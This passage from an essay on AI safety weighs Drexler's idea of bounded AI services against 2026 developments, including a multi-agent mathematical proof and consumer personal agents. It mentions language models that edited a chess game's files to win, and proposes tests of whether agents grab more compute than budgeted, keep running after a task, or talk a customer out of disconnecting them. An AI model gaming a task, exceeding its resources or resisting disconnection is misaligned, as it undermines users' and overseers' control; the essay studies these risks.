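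Reasoning models work differently from AlphaZero, however. Developers train them by rewarding good answers, and the models learn how to break down a problem and when to try something else. Nobody writes the search or lists the options in advance. The participant's description of planning therefore looks dated, although these models do at least write much of their reasoning in ordinary language.

Shah has suggested that planning might also stay safe if AI improves mainly by searching more efficiently through the same kinds of plan, rather than by considering a wider range. AlphaZero improved this way, since it considered only legal moves however strong it got. But the language models Palisade tested considered editing the game's files as well as playing moves, so developers can't count on a capable model to keep to the kinds of plan they had in mind.

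### Ten thousand agents and one theorem

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, that is about a century of work for a single agent.

Drexler could fairly count this as a success for bounded services. The task had a clear end, and its output was a proof that a separate program could check, so no one had to trust the agents that wrote it. Thousands of workers each did a part, and together they produced a result that no mathematician had published. This is strong evidence that bounded tasks are good for more than small jobs.

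Ngo's comments suggest a different reading. Something had to choose which approaches to try, move agents between them and combine their results. If an AI did this, it was acting as the overseer that Ngo worried about, and it may have done most of the planning. How much the agents decided is harder to judge because credit for the method is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and a colleague, while OpenAI denies having seen that work.

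The result tests Yudkowsky's view much less. Mathematics resembles his logical chess, because a proof checker applies a complete set of rules and nobody can influence its verdict by other means. He had already said that he could accept AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, so a proof of another great theorem doesn't count against his view. The result does show that an extremely hard task can still have a success condition that a computer can check.

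An experiment could measure how much an AI coordinator contributes. Researchers would give the same agents the same hard problems and computing budget under two arrangements. In one, the coordinator divides up the work as it likes. In the other, the agents follow a division of labour that people wrote in advance. If the coordinator's teams solve 60% of the problems and the fixed teams 55%, then services with known tasks are nearly competitive, as Drexler hopes. If the fixed teams solve only 5%, Ngo was right that people can't specify the parts without losing most of the benefit.

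A good coordinator might still be bounded, since its goal could end with the proof. The researchers should therefore also give it chances to take more computers than its budget allows, or to keep its agents running after the proof is finished. Taking extra computers during the task would be evidence against bounded tasks as a safeguard, while keeping the agents running afterwards would be evidence that its goal wasn't bounded.

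### Agents that browse and buy

Personal agents work in a much more open domain than mathematics. In December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to Fortune, Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through accounts the user connects. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's competing agent, in a month and a half.

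These numbers suggest that many people want one general helper rather than a catalogue of services, although people who open an account may not let an agent spend their money. Drexler's title about "no compelling value" is consistent with this, because he doubted only the value of a self-modifying agent with goals of its own and accepted that general agents could be useful as services. He also expected a service that would coordinate the others behind a seamless interface, which is a reasonable description of a personal agent.

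Whether such an agent is bounded depends on what it treats as its task. Suppose a customer asks for a flight, and one ticket costs $200 while another costs $210 but comes with a $30 voucher for the next trip. An agent that considers only this flight buys the $200 ticket, while one that plans ahead buys the $210 ticket, because if the next flight also costs $200, the two trips come to $380 instead of $400.

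A frequent traveller would prefer the second agent, as would anyone who wants help with a budget, a career or an illness, since decisions about these affect each other for years. This is a problem for the premise that valuable tasks can stay bounded, because customers are paying partly for the longer view. Drexler would probably have the agent show both tickets and explain the difference. That keeps each errand bounded, but the customer has to make many more decisions, and people buy personal agents largely to avoid making them.

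An agent may buy the voucher because it has learned that travellers like vouchers, so the purchase doesn't prove that it has a lasting goal. A better test would be to tell the agent, in the middle of an errand, that the customer plans to disconnect its accounts tomorrow. An agent that is planning for the customer's whole year might rush through some purchases or try to talk the customer out of it, while one that only has to finish today's errand has no reason to do either. Researchers would have to compare this with the agent's behaviour when the customer plans to keep the accounts connected, and rule out ordinary helpfulness, such as a reminder about a bill due next week.

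The result could change even if the model stayed the same. A company that now scores its agent after each purchase could start scoring it on the customer's satisfaction at the end of the year, and the company would have an obvious commercial reason to do so.
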